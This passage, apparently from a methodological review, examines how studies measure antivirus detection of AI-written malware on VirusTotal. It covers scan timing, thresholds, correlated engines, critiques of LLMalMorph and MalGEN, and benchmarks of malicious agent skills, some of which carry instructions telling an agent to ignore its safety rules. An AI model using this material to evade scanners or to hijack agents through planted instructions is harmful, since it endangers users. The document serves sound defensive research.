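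Because samples are shared with vendors, a second team that checks published work by scanning the same samples a year later will probably find more detections than the first team did. The first team measured files that vendors had not yet seen, and nobody can repeat that measurement with those files. The higher count doesn't mean that the first team made a mistake or that the AI model has become less dangerous.

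VirusTotal's paid Private Scanning option avoids sharing by keeping a file within the customer's organization. Its reports include some analysis, such as a record of what the program does in a sandbox, but they omit the antivirus engines' verdicts, so a researcher can't use the option to measure detection rates. Omitting the verdicts makes sense, because a private service that listed them would give criminals much the same help as the checking websites that authorities seized in May 2025.

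Researchers who measure a detection rate with VirusTotal also disclose their samples to vendors. This benefits the public because defenders see the samples. It is a drawback only for measurement, mainly in studies that scan the same files repeatedly or compare files with different histories.

### Two AI models tested a month apart

Drift is most likely to mislead when a study compares AI models, because developers release them at different times and researchers tend to test each one when it appears. The invented figures below show the average share of engines that flag a file from each of two models, A and B, whose malware is equally easy to detect.

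| When the scan takes place | Model A's files | Model B's files |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, on first upload | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| April 2, on first upload | 56 percent | 56 percent |
| April 2, after a first upload on March 2 | 60 percent | 60 percent |

The two columns are identical, so there is no difference between the models. Engine updates during March add six points to the detection rate for new files. The rate is another four points higher for files that vendors have had since March 2.

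Suppose a researcher scans Model A's files on March 2 and Model B's on April 2, when B comes out. The detection rates are 50 and 56 percent, and the whole difference comes from the change of date. The researcher might wrongly report that A's malware is harder to detect, and perhaps credit B's developer with better safeguards.

The researcher might try to correct this by scanning A's old files again on April 2, alongside B's new ones. The same engines then scan both sets, but vendors have had A's files for a month. A scores 60 percent and B scores 56 percent, so the ranking reverses and B appears more dangerous. The comparison is fair only if both sets go to VirusTotal for the first time on the same day, which gives 50 percent each in March or 56 percent each in April.

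Scanning on the same days helps because most changes to the engines then affect both sets. If an engine performs badly one day, as happened in the 2018–2019 study, it is likely to disturb the results for both A and B. Repeating the scans on three consecutive days also makes it easier to spot glitches that affect only one set.

Even then, unexplained changes can favor one set by chance, especially if the sets are small. If the two models write similar code, a vendor's response to A's files may also catch some of B's, so the later scans are not independent of each other. By April, vendors could also have seen months of malware that criminals wrote with A, the older model, but only a few days' worth from B. B's files would then be harder to detect because B is new, and that advantage might disappear once vendors had seen more of its output.

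Differences between models are often small enough for these effects to matter. In *MalGEN*, the average share of engines that flagged a file varied by only 3.3 percentage points across the language models. The detection rate for the samples that Haq and colleagues followed rose by more than that in a month. That rate was far higher to begin with, so malware that few engines flag may drift by a different amount. Still, a reader would need to know that the scans took place on the same days before treating such a spread as a difference between models.

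The problem grows when a developer repeats a test with each new release and plots the results over several years. If engines improve during that time, a falling evasion rate could make newer models look safer even if they write malware just as well. Re-scanning the old files doesn't solve this, because vendors have had years to add detection for them. The developer would need to generate new samples from the old model and scan them on the same day as the new model's samples, which is impossible if the old model is no longer available.

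## Turning seventy verdicts into one number

Even when a study scans all its files on the same day, the scans can support very different claims about how much AI-written malware escapes detection, depending on how the researchers combine the engines' verdicts.

### Four common scores

The simplest score counts a file as detected if any engine flags it. Many researchers instead set a threshold, the number of engines that must flag a file before they count it as malicious. Some consult only a few engines they trust. Others avoid a yes-or-no label and report the share of engines that flag the file. The table applies all four scores to three invented files, each with verdicts from 70 engines, five of which the researchers trust.

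| | File A | File B | File C | Result for the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines that flag the file | 1 | 6 | 35 | |
| Trusted engines that flag it | 0 | 1 | 5 | |
| Score: any engine | Detected | Detected | Detected | 0 percent of files evade |
| Score: any trusted engine | Missed | Detected | Detected | 33 percent of files evade |
| Score: at least ten engines | Missed | Missed | Detected | 67 percent of files evade |
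| Score: share of engines | 1.4 percent | 8.6 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent of verdicts are misses |

Depending on how it is calculated, the "evasion rate" for these files could be anything from 0 to 80 percent without any arithmetic error. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which calculation was used.

The share of engines preserves the most information about a single file, but an average share can hide how detections are spread across files. The average here is 20 percent, but it would also be 20 percent if exactly 14 of the 70 engines flagged every file. Two files can also have the same share even though different engines examined them, because VirusTotal's list of engines changes. The 971,000 reports behind *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) included 97 different engines, although VirusTotal's list then had only 76.

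### What researchers choose

The survey of 115 papers by Zhu and colleagues also recorded how researchers combined the verdicts. The method was unclear in 22 papers. Eighty-two of the other 93 used a threshold: 50 set it at one engine, 24 set it at a higher number, and eight required a percentage of the engines. Only two papers required as many as 40 engines.

Ten papers relied on engines with a good reputation, but the researchers gave no clear criterion for choosing them, and their lists differed. One team trusted five engines, only two of which were on another team's list. Ten papers used VirusTotal's results without combining them into a label. Some did this to show that altered malware could escape detection, much as AI researchers do now.

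*Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports that most papers still use a threshold and that thresholds as high as 40 are rare.

A threshold of one suits a researcher who would rather investigate a harmless file than overlook a malicious one. But a single engine that flags files too readily can then cause harmless ones to be labeled malicious. *DomainHarvester* (2024), a study of web domains rather than files, found that more than 80 percent of the false positives at this threshold were domains that no engine outside a group of three had flagged.

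### Stable labels can still be wrong

Zhu and colleagues used their year of daily scans to test how often a file's combined label would change under each threshold.

| Threshold | Files whose combined label changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 engine | 41.6 percent |
| 2 engines | 3.1 percent |
| 3 to 31 engines | Under 10 percent |
| 32 to 39 engines | Under 30 percent |
| 40 engines | 30.2 percent |
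| 50 engines | 45.0 percent |

At a threshold of one, a single engine's one-day glitch can change a file's label from "benign" to "malicious". A threshold of two removes most of this problem, because two engines rarely make the same mistake about an otherwise unflagged file on the same day. Labels become unstable again at very high thresholds, probably because many malicious files have 40 or 50 flags and a few changed verdicts can move them across the threshold. The team describes labels as likely to be stable at any threshold from 2 to 39, although "stable" is an overstatement near the top of that range.

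A stable label isn't necessarily correct. With 65 engines, a threshold of 66 would label every file "benign", and those labels would never change. To test correctness, the team measured recall and precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) on its smaller sets of ransomware and harmless programs.

Thresholds between 2 and 15 worked well when the harmless programs were ordinary ones. Results were much worse for harmless programs protected against copying and reverse engineering, as some commercial software is. About a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70 percent of these programs. Precision rose above 95 percent only at thresholds of roughly 45 to 55, where the engines together caught about half of the ransomware. These thresholds were also among the least stable in the main set, so a researcher couldn't have obtained labels for protected programs that were both precise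 and stable.

Using only trusted engines didn't solve the problem. The team tested nine that earlier papers had relied on. When a flag from any one of them was enough to label a file malicious, only 1.8 percent of files in the main set ever changed label, a smaller share than at any threshold in the table. But with the protected programs, reaching 90 percent precision again meant missing about half of the ransomware. The exact numbers may not hold outside this small ransomware set.

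### Labeling malware and scoring evasion

Most advice about thresholds comes from people who build datasets, whose needs differ from those of someone measuring evasion. For the Android dataset LAMDA, Haque and colleagues labeled an app benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded apps with one to three flags as uncertain. Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) also used a threshold of four for *MH-1M*, their collection of 1.34 million Android apps. They note that one or two flags may be a false positive, whereas researchers generally accept eight or more as a sign of real malware.

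Discarding doubtful files is reasonable when there are a million others to choose from, but it would ruin a study of evasion, because those files include the malware that almost escaped detection. Under LAMDA's rule, an AI-written program that no engine flags would count as benign, and one with three flags would be discarded. Every remaining malicious file would have at least four flags, so the detection rate at that threshold would be 100 percent by definition.

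Raising the threshold also changes which kinds of malware remain. LAMDA contains 2,985 malicious apps that the team's naming software could not assign to any known family. More than half of them, 1,643, have exactly four flags, and only 101 have ten or more, so a threshold of ten would remove 97 percent of this group. Some of the excluded apps might be false positives, but others might be unfamiliar malware, which a study of AI-written code most needs to include.

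A high threshold is a cautious choice for labeling malware because more scanners must agree before a file is called malicious. It is less cautious in a study of evasion, where a malicious file with six flags counts as detected at a threshold of four but as an evasion at a threshold of ten. A researcher who copies a high threshold from a dataset paper will therefore report more evasion.

### Why engines are not independent votes

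Each of these scores counts every engine's verdict separately, but many products share technology. *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for naming malware families, lists the main reasons: vendors license their engines to other companies, one company may own several products, and some products copy the results of others. The tool counts matching labels from related products as one vote. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products in its data that use the same licensed engine to varying degrees, often together with their own technology. If that engine fails to recognize a file, up to 11 products could miss it for the same reason.

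Zhu and colleagues looked for such connections in their daily scans by comparing when each pair of engines changed their verdicts on the same file and how long the verdicts lasted. They then grouped the engines that behaved most alike. Sixteen of the 65 engines fell into five groups of near-duplicates. The largest group had six members, and a typical pair in it had almost identical records on 98 percent of the files. Some groups had an obvious explanation, such as the merger of the companies behind AVG and Avast, but others included engines from separate companies.

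The team also found engines that tended to change a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. This pattern is consistent with copying, but both vendors may have received the same new information.

A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much these connections matter. Suppose there are *n* engines, their verdicts vary equally, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. If the engines were independent, averaging their verdicts would divide the variance, a measure of random error, by *n*. Correlated engines share some of their errors, so averaging removes less of the error, and the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent engines. The average is therefore only as precise as one from this number of independent engines:

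*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, 70 engines are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones (70 divided by 21.7). Doubling the number to 140 would raise this only to 3.3. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 70 engines would be equivalent to about nine independent ones.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and real engines are not all equally correlated. Correlation matters when someone uses the 70 verdicts to estimate how well antivirus products in general would recognize the file, because correlated verdicts provide much less evidence than 70 independent ones would. It doesn't affect a simple count, such as "35 of these 70 engines flagged the file".

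Establishing why engines agree is harder. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* investigates this with its 25.1 million reports covering 93 engines. For each pair of engines, the researchers calculated how often the two gave the same verdict on files that both had scanned, then split the table of these rates into layers. Each layer assigns one number to every engine, and multiplying two engines' numbers gives the amount of their agreement that the layer explains. The software finds the layer that explains the most, subtracts it, and repeats until a new layer would explain less than 0.1 percent.

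The researchers interpret these layers as direct links between engines, such as copying or shared technology. Sixteen layers explained about 61 percent of the agreement. The researchers conclude that direct links explain less than people in the industry had assumed and that more complicated relationships must account for much of the rest.

However, two engines with no connection can agree because both are right. If two independent engines each catch 80 percent of malware, they will both flag 64 percent of malicious files and both miss 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent. Some of the unexplained agreement may therefore come from accuracy. For the same reason, a percentage of agreement can't be used as the correlation in the formula above.

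The researchers also applied a version of the decomposition for data over time, the "Temporal Rank-1 Similarity Matrix", to 121 months of scans. It explained an average of 74 percent of the agreement and showed that relationships between engines could change quickly. Agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.68 in early 2009, when VirusTotal dropped 14 engines, but it also shifted in periods when the set of engines stayed the same. A correction based on an old list of related engines may therefore be out of date. The researchers recommend weighting engines differently and adjusting the weights over time.

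### LLMalMorph: a fall from what?

*LLMalMorph* (2025) measures evasion by the share of engines that flag a file. The team used an open language model, one that anyone can download and run, to rewrite parts of ten Windows malware programs, producing 618 variants. They scanned each variant three times on VirusTotal and averaged the results. Unlike He and colleagues in the ISSTA study, they also reported detection rates for the original programs, so readers can see how much the rewriting changed detection.

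In the paper's detailed results, the average detection rate for a simple program called Exeinfector fell by 31 percentage points, from 72 percent of engines to 40.7 percent, so about 28 of 70 engines still flagged the average variant. This is a relative reduction of 43 percent. The introduction understates the result by describing it as an average reduction of 31 percent "relative to" the original detection rate, which would leave a rate of about 50 percent, or 35 of 70 engines.

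Exeinfector had by far the largest fall among the programs below. The last column converts the average rate into a number of engines, assuming a total of 70.

| Program | Original rate | Average rate of variants | Fall in percentage points | Engines still flagging the average variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0 percent | 40.7 percent | 31.3 | 28 |
| RansomWar | 65.7 percent | 50.3 percent | 15.5 | 35 |
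| HiddenVNC | 76.5 percent | 64.7 percent | 11.8 | 45 |
| Dexter | 83.0 percent | 72.2 percent | 10.8 | 51 |
| Fungus | 73.6 percent | 63.2 percent | 10.5 | 44 |
| Conti | 65.3 percent | 63.7 percent | 1.6 | 45 |

Some detection rates fell by more than the averages, but about 20 of 70 engines still flagged even the RansomWar variant with the lowest rate. The "any engine" score therefore counts that variant as detected.

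The smaller drops are hard to interpret because the engines' verdicts are correlated. A drop of 10 to 12 percentage points is seven or eight engines. Several vendors may have independently failed to recognize the new code, or one widely licensed engine may have failed, along with the products that use it. The average rate would be the same in both cases.

The paper also reports that 449 of the 618 variants, or 73 percent, had lower detection rates than the originals, counting any decrease, however small. That is well above the roughly half that random variation would have produced if the rewriting had made no difference, and for five of the ten programs every variant had a lower rate. But the 618 variants come from only ten programs, so they are not independent tests, and the count includes variants whether or not they still work.

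The evidence that AI made the difference is weak. The team compared its AI variants of four programs with variants from an existing tool that doesn't use a language model. The average detection rate for the AI variants was 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points lower for three programs and 1.6 points higher for the fourth. The paper calls the improvements marginal. The existing tool supplied only one variant of each program, which is too few to show which method generally does better.

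The team repeated its scans on Hybrid Analysis, another online service, and found broadly similar falls in the scores for several programs. For others, the scores jumped because the service sometimes left out the antivirus results and used only its other analyses. Those scores still looked like detection rates but no longer measured the same thing, and the jumps distorted the averages.

### MalGEN: 45.71 percent of what?

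*MalGEN* reports a more alarming number. The team wrote 120 descriptions of malicious tasks and asked eight language models for a Linux version and a Windows version of each. Of the 1,920 attempts, 977 produced an executable program, and 45.71 percent of these programs were undetected, meaning that no VirusTotal engine flagged them.

Counting a file as evasive only if no scanner flags it is the most demanding definition of evasion in common use. Results under this definition are not comparable with the rates in *LLMalMorph*, where a program can have a much lower detection rate and still have dozens of flags. *LLMalMorph* also rewrote known malware, while the other study generated new programs.

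The 45.71 percent is the average of the eight models' percentages. Pooling the files from all eight models gives 447 undetected out of 977, or 45.75 percent, so the method of averaging makes almost no difference. The choice of denominator matters more, because the 447 undetected programs are only 23 percent of the 1,920 attempts.

The denominator also affects comparisons between models. The model that produced the most executables had 47 percent of them go undetected, and the model that produced the fewest had 46 percent. But in 240 attempts each, the first model produced 92 undetected programs and the second produced 39. The number per attempt better measures how much undetected code a model can supply.

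The medians are harder to explain. The paper gives a median of 3 to 5 flags, depending on the model, which is the count for the middle file when all the files are ranked by flags. The mean detection rates, 3.8 to 7.1 percent, are equivalent to about three to five engines out of 75. But nearly half of the files had no flags, so the middle file should rank only slightly above them.

StarCoder-3B, one of the eight models, produced 118 programs. Of these, 57 had no flags, and the paper gives the model's median as 3.5. If that median covers all 118 programs, it lies between the 59th and 60th when they are ranked by number of flags, so only two of the 61 flagged programs can have had three flags or fewer. Almost every program would then have had either no flags or at least four.

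The team may instead have calculated the medians from the flagged files alone, which would make values of 3 to 5 unsurprising. But StarCoder-3B had 61 flagged files, and the median of an odd number of whole numbers must be a whole number, so its median can't be 3.5. The team does not specify which files the medians cover, and neither explanation fits the numbers well.

Correlated engines could produce the sudden jump from zero flags to four or more. If several products use the same engine, a file that the engine recognizes will gain several flags at once. Shared engines would make the first explanation more plausible, but confirming it would require the number of flags for each file and the names of the engines. Sharing would also mean that fewer independent detectors had recognized a typical flagged program than it has flags.

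The low counts are also ambiguous because *MalGEN*'s VirusTotal results include no harmless programs built with the same tools. Without them, there is no way to tell whether an engine flagged a file because it detected something malicious or only because the program was unfamiliar. By the standard Bragança and colleagues describe, one or two flags might be false positives.

The team tested only small open models, with 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It left out closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, because they often refuse malicious requests. We can therefore infer little from the results about the much larger models that now write most AI-generated code. Those models would probably produce executables in more of the 1,920 attempts, but engines might miss a larger or smaller share of those executables.

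The results also don't show that any of the eight models was better at evasion than the others. The undetected share ranged from 43 to 48 percent, and most models produced between 85 and 127 programs. With so few programs, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

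## Whether the test samples are harmful, and where they came from

All the scores in the previous section count an unflagged file as a miss, which is right only if the file is malicious. But language models sometimes write programs that crash, do nothing or do something other than what the prompt requested, so a claim that malware went undetected needs evidence that the malware worked.

### Evidence that a sample works

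The weakest evidence that a sample is harmful is that the model's code became a program a computer can run. In *MalGEN*, 977 of 1,920 attempts reached this stage, after basic checks for errors such as faulty syntax. The team also ran the programs in a sandbox and recorded their behavior, which is better evidence because a program can start normally and still fail to steal or damage anything. But the sandbox had no network connection, so the recordings can't show whether a program meant to send stolen data to an attacker would have succeeded.

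Even a moderate number of broken programs could change the result. If, for example, 195 of the 977 programs did nothing harmful and no engine flagged them, excluding them would lower the undetected share from 46 to 32 percent.

Broken samples can also inflate the number of detections. An engine that scans a file without running it may flag a program that contains recognizable malicious code but crashes on launch, and so could not have hurt anyone. Researchers therefore have to check the flagged files as well as the unflagged ones.

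Zhu and colleagues chose ransomware partly because its harm is easy to see, and they ran all 120 of their samples by hand. They also found that the vendors of 57 of the 65 engines advertise protection against ransomware, so when one of those engines missed a sample, it failed at something its vendor claims it can do.

Checking samples by hand is practical for 120 files but not for thousands, and an automated check can miss things. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for add-ons to AI agents, points out that one sandbox run without a malicious action doesn't prove an item harmless, because the run may not have reached the malicious part. A study that discards every sample that did nothing malicious in a single run may therefore lose some working malware.

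### Two comparisons to look for

To explain a scan result, a reader needs working malware, harmless files that the researchers produced in the same way, and malware that they altered with ordinary tools that don't use AI. The harmless files show whether engines detect what a program does or only how it was built. The malware altered without AI shows whether AI made any difference. The invented figures below are for 100 files of each kind, and all the malware works.

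| Files scanned | Unflagged in study 1 | Unflagged in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written malware | 46 | 46 |
| Harmless programs that the same AI wrote with the same tools | 47 | 98 |
| Malware altered with ordinary, non-AI tools | 45 | 12 |

In study 1, engines flag about half of the AI-written programs whether or not they are malicious, so a flag is almost no evidence of harm. Ordinary tools also get as much malware past the engines as the AI does. In study 2, engines rarely flag harmless programs but flag 54 of the malicious ones, so they evidently detect something malicious. They still miss many more of the AI's files than of the others. A researcher who scanned only AI-written malware would report 46 percent evasion in both studies.

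*MalGEN*'s methods instead compare the full system, in which several AI components divide up the work, with a single language model that wrote each program alone. This tests whether the system is good at producing programs. It doesn't make up for the lack of harmless programs in the study's scans, or show how engines would treat malware written by people.

*LLMalMorph* scanned the original malware and also tried a tool that doesn't use a language model, though with only one variant of each program. Unit 42's JavaScript study published before-and-after counts for a single script. These checks are useful, but neither study includes harmless files rewritten in the same way.

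Zhu and colleagues did include such files, although their study was not about AI. They made 80 harmless files by applying the same copy-protection software they had used on the ransomware to a simple sorting program and a text editor.

Many engines flagged both these protected harmless programs and the ransomware, so no threshold separated the two groups well. The team would not have noticed this problem if it had scanned only its unprotected harmless programs.

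This result makes a fall in detections harder to interpret. Suppose 40 engines flag a protected piece of malware, but only 25 flag it after a language model rewrites it. The other 15 may have detected the malware itself at first and missed it after the rewrite. But some of them may have flagged only the protection and never detected the malware. Scanning a harmless program before and after the same changes would help distinguish these cases.

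### Why a detection score needs a false-positive test

Companies that test antivirus products count false alarms as well as detections. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that a vendor can easily achieve a high malware score by making its product flag more files, which also causes more false positives. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test on clean files, 20 products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each, and nine exceeded the organization's limit of ten.

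Nobody can collect every legitimate file, so these counts are better for comparing products than for estimating how often users see a false alarm. The organization also counts several alarms about parts of the same application as one. Still, a product with 54 false alarms probably flags unfamiliar files more readily than one with two. It might therefore catch more AI-written malware without being better at recognizing malicious behavior.

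Many products can make the same mistake. According to the detailed lists, 15 of the 20 products flagged some part of the same clean software package. If their vendors' engines gave the same verdicts on VirusTotal, a study with a threshold of ten would have labeled that software as malware. Several of these products have identical lists of false alarms, which suggests that they share technology and that the 15 verdicts are not all independent.

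Errors may also spread when vendors copy one another's detections, which AV-Comparatives reports seeing more and more often. It says vendors sometimes defend a false alarm by arguing that the file must be malware because other vendors detect it on a multi-engine scanner, and it rejects this argument. A harmless file may therefore gain flags because it already has some, so a high count does not prove that the file is malicious.

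A study needs harmless files from the same source as the malware, even if it also has a general collection of clean files. Established software may have many users and a long record, while every program in a study of AI-written malware is new. A detector that rarely flags established software may still flag many new programs, whether or not they are harmful.

Recall can mislead by itself. Truong-Le and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless add-ons for AI agents. Two of the scanners each caught 73 of the malicious add-ons, a recall of 91 percent, so they would have looked equally good without the harmless set. But one flagged 33 of the harmless add-ons, and the other flagged 49. The second scanner also raised more alerts on average for a harmless add-on (106) than for a malicious one (60).

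Some of the add-ons labelled harmless in that study may not be. The researchers drew the 60 harmless add-ons for the test from a collection of 300, of which 200 came from a public list, and they had not checked for themselves that these 200 were safe. A few of the apparent false positives could therefore be correct detections, but mislabelling is unlikely to account for most of them.

### A benchmark that runs its samples

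The add-ons are called agent skills. Each is a package containing a file of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular task. An AI agent reads the file when a user's request calls for it. People share skills through public registries such as ClawHub, which serves the AI agent OpenClaw. A malicious skill may contain harmful code, or it may consist entirely of ordinary sentences meant to make the agent do something its user doesn't want.

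*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones for testing detectors. A language model generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, another 703 were real skills that people had published, and 27 came from the test files of existing detection tools. The published skills turned out to be much alike, so the researchers generated skills covering 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behavior and placement within the skill.

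The researchers ran each generated skill before accepting it. They had a working AI agent load the skill in a sandbox, gave the agent a request that fitted the skill's stated purpose, and logged the files, programs and network connections involved. A skill passed if the logs contained at least one of its intended malicious actions, or if a second language model reviewed the evidence and confirmed such an action with at least 70 percent confidence.

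| Type of generated skill | Candidates | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 1,425 | 1,346 | 5.5 percent |
| Malicious instructions only | 1,714 | 1,300 | 24.2 percent |
| Instructions and code that work together | 618 | 568 | 8.1 percent |
| All | 3,757 | 3,214 | 14.5 percent |

About one candidate in seven failed. A study that skipped this check would have included 543 skills that had shown no malicious behavior, and might have reported the unflagged ones as evasions. The pipeline retried rejected skills up to three times before discarding them, so the failure rate among first attempts was probably higher. Failure rates also differed between types, so an AI model that produces more instruction-only skills than another may also produce more broken ones and appear better at evading detection.

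A skill could pass without its attack succeeding. An instruction-only skill passed whether the agent obeyed the malicious instructions or recognized and refused them. This is a reasonable way to establish that the skill contains an attack, but not that the attack works. A skill with code could pass just by trying to contact a specified internet address, even if nothing harmful was there. Most left more evidence than that, and the median skill with malicious code had seven matching records.

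Two researchers also examined a random sample of 300 accepted skills and agreed that all of them were malicious and correctly labeled, so the true error rate is probably below about 1 percent. They reviewed only accepted skills, so their review can't show how many working skills the pipeline rejected. The team did not run the 703 wild skills. Instead, two researchers read each skill's code and instructions, which gives good evidence of malicious intent but weaker evidence that the skill still works.

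### Why VirusTotal caught 88 percent of one set and 7 percent of another

Guo and colleagues report that VirusTotal's recall was 21.6 percent on the whole set of malicious skills and 87.9 percent on the wild ones. That is 851 of 3,944 skills and 618 of 703, respectively. VirusTotal therefore detected 233 of the other 3,241 skills, a recall of 7.2 percent.

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of samples. If wild skills had made up half of the benchmark, recall would have been about 48 percent with the same detection rate for each kind. VirusTotal ranked ninth by recall on the full set among the 12 detector configurations in the main test. The paper describes VirusTotal as one of the two leaders on the wild skills, but this seems to be a mistake, because the paper's breakdown by behavior implies that another scanner caught at least 92 percent of them.

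The study doesn't support the claim that VirusTotal catches 88 percent of human-made malware and only 7 percent of AI-made malware. Nobody established whether the wild skills were written with AI, and the two sets differ in several other ways.

One difference is that security companies already knew about many of the wild skills, while the generated skills were new. The researchers began their search with public reports of malicious skills, then looked for others from the same accounts. Vendors had a chance to study these attacks and add ways to recognize them before the researchers ran their scans.

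The wild skills were also very similar to each other. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703, and 609 were designed to install malware. VirusTotal's results for these were very different from its results for the rest.

| Skills | Number | VirusTotal flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, designed to install malware | 609 | 605 | 99.3 percent |
| Wild, all other types | 94 | 13 | 14 percent |
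| Generated, or from other tools' test files | 3,241 | 233 | 7.2 percent |

VirusTotal did nearly as badly on real skills as on generated ones, except on the most common type of attack. Its high recall on the wild set mainly reflects its success against that type, which came largely from a few sources.

VirusTotal probably owes much of this success to familiarity with the wild samples. The benchmark also includes 220 generated skills designed to install malware. VirusTotal's recall for this type across the whole benchmark was 73.3 percent, so it flagged at most about 22 of the 220 generated skills, although it caught nearly all the wild ones.

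But the wild and generated skills may differ in more than age. Guo and colleagues attribute VirusTotal's success in detecting the wild skills to the malicious programs, download methods and known harmful packages in them. A generated skill can pass the sandbox check without leading to any real malware, so an engine may have nothing to recognize. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, a researcher would need to know what VirusTotal reported when each wild skill first appeared.

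A second explanation is that many of the generated skills were outside a malware scanner's scope, including 1,300 that contained only written instructions and no malicious code. VirusTotal's engines mainly look for harmful files and addresses, so it isn't surprising that they don't flag a paragraph of English that tells an agent to ignore its safety rules. Counting these skills as evasions faults the engines for missing something they weren't mainly designed to detect. The low score is still useful to someone who might rely on VirusTotal to vet skills, because it shows that the service isn't enough on its own.

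But scope can't explain most of the gap. The other 1,914 generated skills did contain malicious code, and even if all 233 detections came from this group, VirusTotal's recall on it would be only 12 percent. Removing the instruction-only skills raises the figure by five points at most, still far below 88 percent. Familiarity and the presence of real malware are more likely to explain the rest, but the study can't separate their effects.

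The benchmark also includes 4,000 harmless skills, so a detector's recall can be weighed against its false positives. VirusTotal had low recall but flagged only four of the harmless skills. The detector with the highest recall in the main test caught 98.4 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones. In a further test of tools designed for related purposes, one had perfect recall but was useless because it flagged every harmless skill too.

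### Three scanners on ClawHub

VirusTotal's four false positives may make it look more accurate than it is. For their harmless samples, Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, all of which had passed the registry's security checks. VirusTotal is one of those checks, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). If the registry tends to remove or restrict skills that VirusTotal flags, the sample will contain few of them.

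Koc and colleagues work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, whose teams built the registry's checking system. They analyzed 67,453 skills from a snapshot taken on May 31, 2026. Besides VirusTotal, the system uses a static analysis tool, which looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to help judge whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky. At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 29,153 (81.9 percent) were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three.

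Most of that 81.9 percent comes from one scanner, SkillSpector, which accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills (91 percent) because it flags almost half of everything on the registry. Its flags are warnings about risk, not findings that a skill is malicious. For instance, SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to a user's computer, even though this behavior was openly disclosed and the registry considered the skill clean.

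The scanners still disagree when SkillSpector is left out. VirusTotal or the static analysis tool flagged 9,073 skills, but both flagged only 586 of them. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills, when about 2,545 would be expected by chance. The scanners largely look for different things, so a skill that only one of them flags has not necessarily evaded the other two.

After the scanners finish, an AI model reviews their results along with information about the skill's origin and gives a final verdict. The table shows how often VirusTotal had flagged the skills in each category.

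| Registry's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 (4.4 percent) |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 (12.7 percent) |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 (72.8 percent) |

The reviewing model had VirusTotal's results when it classified skills as malicious, so some of the agreement between them comes from that shared information, and the 73 percent in the last row is not an independent measure of recall.

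The model's verdicts often differed from VirusTotal's. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills as malicious, and the model classified only 150 of them that way. Of the model's 206 malicious verdicts, 50 were for skills that no scanner had flagged. Nobody knows how many of the 150 it would have classified as malicious without VirusTotal's flag. The malicious verdict also covers more than malware. One skill that received it openly promoted ways around websites' checks for automated visitors, which could harm those websites but not necessarily the person who installed the skill.

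Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" rather than ground truth, and present their work as a study of disagreement, not accuracy. The low overlap supports their argument that a registry shouldn't rely on any single scanner to allow or block a skill, but the study can't show which scanner is most often right.

To establish whether the skills are harmful, someone has to judge them without looking at the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills from the same registry this way and then discuss their disagreements. The researchers weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills whose exact files they could recover. VirusTotal flagged 25 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a flag, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The reviewers also wanted to flag 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

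These figures don't measure malware detection either, because the reviewers could flag a skill for any concern that called for human review, including risks to privacy or money. But their judgments were independent of VirusTotal, which makes the 25 percent easier to interpret than the 73 percent. VirusTotal also flagged about 15 percent of the skills the reviewers considered acceptable. It flagged 4.4 percent of the skills the registry called clean, and 0.1 percent of the popular skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

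## Whether a scanner's verdict matches the protection on a real computer

A study that scans working malware alongside suitable harmless files still gets its detection rates from engines running inside VirusTotal, while people protect their computers with complete security products. Either a vendor's engine or its complete product can flag a file that the other misses, so a VirusTotal result may make an AI model look more or less dangerous than it is.

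### VirusTotal's objection to comparisons

In 2007, a news report called VirusTotal an "independent security-industry benchmark website" and said it had run an experiment in which one company's product beat 32 rivals at blocking a piece of malicious code. VirusTotal (2007) replied that it had run no such experiment, knew nothing about the code and had never tested the product. It added that any product may be the only one to detect a new sample, so detecting one sample doesn't make a product better than the others. VirusTotal republished the reply in 2012 because the issue was still relevant.

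VirusTotal explained that it had not designed the service to compare products. Its engines were command-line versions, which lacked some of the defenses in desktop products, such as behavioral detection and firewalls. VirusTotal also mixed desktop engines with engines for products that guard a network's edge. Vendors may set the network engines to flag files more aggressively, because false positives are less visible there. For a fair comparison, testers would have to run a representative collection of genuine malware on a real computer with each product installed. According to VirusTotal, nobody was doing this in 2007.

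Harley and Canto (2011), in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning*, called the use of multi-engine scanners to rank products "pseudo-testing". Harley worked with the antivirus company ESET and Canto for the company behind VirusTotal. They mocked tests in which someone collects presumably malicious files, submits them to VirusTotal to measure detection, and uses the same verdicts to confirm that the files are malicious.

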